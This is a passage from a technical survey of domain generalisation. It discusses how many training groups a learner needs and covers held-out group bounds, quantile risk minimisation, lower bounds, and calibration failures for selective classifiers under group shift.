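The 5% is also an average over the draw of the 19 groups. Any particular 19 may happen to be easy, and there is a 14% chance that more than a tenth of the groups in the population have a higher risk than the worst of the 19. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of groups exceed the worst held-out risk, a learner needs 59 held-out groups. The argument also doesn't limit how far the new group's risk can exceed the others.

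Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, use the same reasoning to construct prediction intervals. They fit a model on some of the groups and measure its errors on the rest. For each held-out group, they find the error size that covers, say, 90% of examples. They use a high quantile of these sizes as the half-width of every interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the true outcome for at least 90% of the new group's examples. For δ = 0.05 and 19 held-out groups, the quantile is the largest of the 19 sizes. With 18 groups, no finite interval has this guarantee.

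Duchi and colleagues also show that such a guarantee cannot hold for each particular group without further assumptions, though approximate versions can. On data from neurochemical sensors and species classification, their intervals could be wider than necessary, and a little information from the new group helped shrink them.

### Quantile risk minimisation

The counting argument evaluates an existing predictor. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) uses the same assumption to choose one. The chosen predictor has the lowest α-quantile of risk, which is the smallest number t such that the predictor's risk is at most t in at least a fraction α of the population's groups. At α = 0.5 this is the median group's risk, which equals the average risk if the risks are spread symmetrically. At α = 1 it is the worst group's risk. Values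 in between protect against most groups without letting the rarest ones determine the choice of predictor. CVaR anchor regression makes a similar compromise for shifts in a linear model.

The EQRM algorithm fits a smooth probability distribution to the training risks and minimises its α-quantile. The distribution has a tail beyond the highest training risk, so EQRM penalises predictors with unequal risks, and the penalty grows with α. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's training risks are 10% and 20%. A normal distribution fitted to them has mean 15% and standard deviation 7.1%. Its α-quantile exceeds the shape rule's 25% risk when α is above 0.92, so EQRM chooses the shape rule above that value. Unlike V-REx, EQRM drops colour completely at a finite penalty strength, because it penalises the standard deviation of the risks instead of their variance.

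The 0.92 is not a real probability, though. If groups were random draws, a new group's risk could exceed both held-out risks a third of the time, and two values are too few to show the shape of the tail. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of groups and the data in each grow, and they acknowledge that a precise estimate takes many groups.

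They therefore tested the method on data with many groups. In iWildCam, the task is to name the animal species in a photograph, and each group is one automatic camera. There were 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table shows the cross-entropy loss across the test cameras.

| Method | Average | Median | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
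| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO had the highest loss even on the worst test camera, which suggests that the hardest training camera was a poor guide to the hardest new one. EQRM with α = 0.9 had the lowest 90th percentile, as intended. Surprisingly, it also beat ERM on average, which is what ERM targets. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras were not random draws, since test groups in the WILDS benchmarks tend to be harder.

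On a collection of molecules with more than 40,000 training groups, ERM had the lowest average loss (0.051, against 0.053 for EQRM with α = 0.99), but EQRM reduced the worst group's loss from 16.0 to 7.2. The published quantiles for IRM and group DRO on this task repeat those from iWildCam, so only the comparison with ERM is usable. On the original Colored MNIST, EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy when the network was first trained with ERM and 53.4% when it was randomly initialized, almost the same as V-REx. On the five main DomainBed benchmarks, EQRM averaged 64.1% and ERM 63.3%.

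### How many groups a learner needs

*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves that the number of training groups limits how well any method can do. The proof uses a population in which labels differ between groups. Suppose an input has label 1 in 52% of groups and label 0 in the rest. Always predicting 1 is wrong in 48% of groups and always predicting 0 is wrong in 52%, so a learner has to find out which label is more common. Because the label never varies within a group, a million examples from one group give no more information about this than one example does. It takes about 2,500 groups for an observed share of 52% to be two standard errors above one half.

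For m such inputs, a class of predictors that can label them in every possible way, and E training groups with unlimited data in each, the excess risk of any method on the worst such population is at least

c · min((m − 1)/(Eh), √((m − 1)/E)).

Excess risk is the average risk over the population minus the lowest that any single predictor can reach. The constant c is unspecified, and h, which is 0.04 in the example, measures how far the labels are from an even split between groups. When the split is nearly even, halving the excess risk takes four times as many groups. In the linear shift model, about one group per direction is enough.

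Wang, Wu and Zhang use this result to explain why no method clearly beats ERM on DomainBed, whose collections have three to six groups each. They also predict that future methods will fail on such data. The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it concerns the worst possible population. PACS hardly resembles a population in which labels change from group to group, since people label a dog as a dog in photographs, sketches and cartoons. Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute the failures on Colored MNIST to having only two training groups. But ERM would still rely on colour if it had a thousand training groups in which colour agreed with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, so the training data lack a different kind of group.

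Their experiments show that training on more random groups helps. They drew each training group's colour agreement rate at random between 0% and 100% and tested on a group with a rate of 50%. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with 4 groups to 73.1% with 20 and 74.4% with 192, close to 75%, the best accuracy possible from shape alone. IRM's rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. This test measures average performance, which is what random groups guarantee, because 50% is the population's average rate. It does not show how the predictor would do on groups with extreme rates.

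### What few groups can establish

Two recent papers examine what a learner can still achieve with a few groups. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) defines success as finding one predictor that is optimal in every group, seen or unseen. It assumes that hidden causal features determine the outcome by the same rule in every group, and that the training groups together cover all values of those features. It then separates necessary conditions for success from sufficient ones.

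The predictor must be the best possible in every training group, and the features it computes must keep all the information about the causal ones. If a network discards some of that information, no classifier built on its features can succeed everywhere. These two conditions are not enough. For a guarantee, the predictor must also meet one of three further conditions:

- Its features respond to nothing but the causal ones.
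- The training groups contain every combination of causal and spurious features.
- It stays optimal under every transformation of the data that leaves the causal features unchanged.

A learner with few groups cannot check any of the three. Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods pursue one of them in ways that undermine the necessary conditions, for example by aligning groups so closely that useful information is lost.

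Their clearest evidence for this is a test of the information bottleneck, a penalty on how much a network's features reveal about the input. With sketches held out of PACS, raising the penalty's strength from 1 to 100 cut accuracy from 82.6% to 44.1%. Averaging a network's parameters over training, which they interpret as a way to keep more information, raised average accuracy on DomainBed from 63.3% to 66.9%, and adding the IRM or V-REx penalty lowered it to about 65%. Their own method, which aligns groups only among examples with similar predictions, scored 64.6% without parameter averaging and 67.9% with it.

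The framework excludes Colored MNIST because no predictor is best in all three of its groups. Predicting from shape fails the first necessary condition because predicting from colour does better in both training groups.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences between training groups can make up for having few groups. When they trained ERM on two Colored MNIST groups in which colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time, it scored 28.3% on the reversed group. With rates of 90% and 50%, it scored 49.5%. The change lowers the pooled agreement from 85% to 70%, which makes colour a worse guide than shape. The pooled agreement matters, not the size of the difference. Groups with rates of 100% and 80% differ by more than the original pair, but their pooled agreement is 90%, which favours colour even more.

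The theorems offered in support of varied groups cannot be right as stated. Their bound on a predictor's errors falls as α rises, but α is only an upper limit on how much the groups differ, so the same groups also allow a larger α, up to a maximum set by the number of groups. With many groups, choosing that maximum brings the bound close to zero for any predictor, even a constant guess. The case for varied groups therefore rests on the experiments, all of which used synthetic data.

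### Do real groups look like random draws?

Patients who visit one laboratory are perhaps the closest to random draws, as long as the instruments and the local population stay the same. Hospitals are a harder case. Eastwood and colleagues concede that independence is rare in practice, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They propose choosing 100 US hospitals at random, collecting labelled data from each, and using the resulting predictor in all US hospitals. This would make the assumption true by design, except for hospitals that open later. Researchers usually work instead with hospitals that keep good records and agree to share them.

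The population of image styles is hard to define. PACS has four styles, and there is no list of all styles from which they could have been drawn. Researchers may also pick unusual test groups on purpose, as Londschien and colleagues did with three of their nine intensive-care databases.

Selection can greatly change the counting argument's 5%. If a tester looks at five new groups and reports the highest risk, that risk exceeds all 19 held-out risks with probability 5/24, or 21%. Selection among the held-out groups can raise the probability further. If the 19 hospitals that shared data are the 19 lowest-risk hospitals of 38, a new hospital's risk exceeds all of theirs with probability 20/39, or 51%.

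A weaker guarantee holds under milder selection. If no kind of group is more than C times as common among the new groups as in the population, the probability is at most C × 5%. Here C is the coverage constant, applied to a population of groups instead of examples.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested systems that answer only when they are confident. A calibration sample sets the confidence threshold, and a statistical bound certifies, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among answered cases stays below a chosen limit. In simulations with six groups, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials when calibration and test examples came from all six, but in 9% to 30% of trials when calibration used three groups and testing used the other three. The certificate treats individual examples as the random draws, so it does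 not account for having sampled only three groups, however many examples they contain.

Which groups are missing matters most. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images on three image generators left out of calibration, with an error limit of 20%. The error rate never exceeded the limit when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the limit in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. A random draw of three of the seven generators would pick the three hardest only one time in 35, but someone designing a demanding test would choose those three.

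They also tried setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest one. In the simulations this cut failures to between 0% and 7%, but with a 10% error limit the system answered only 2% of cases, down from 62%. Even this rule has no guarantee for unseen groups. Treating groups instead of examples as the sample would give a guarantee, but with three calibration groups, a new group's risk can still exceed that of all three a quarter of the time.
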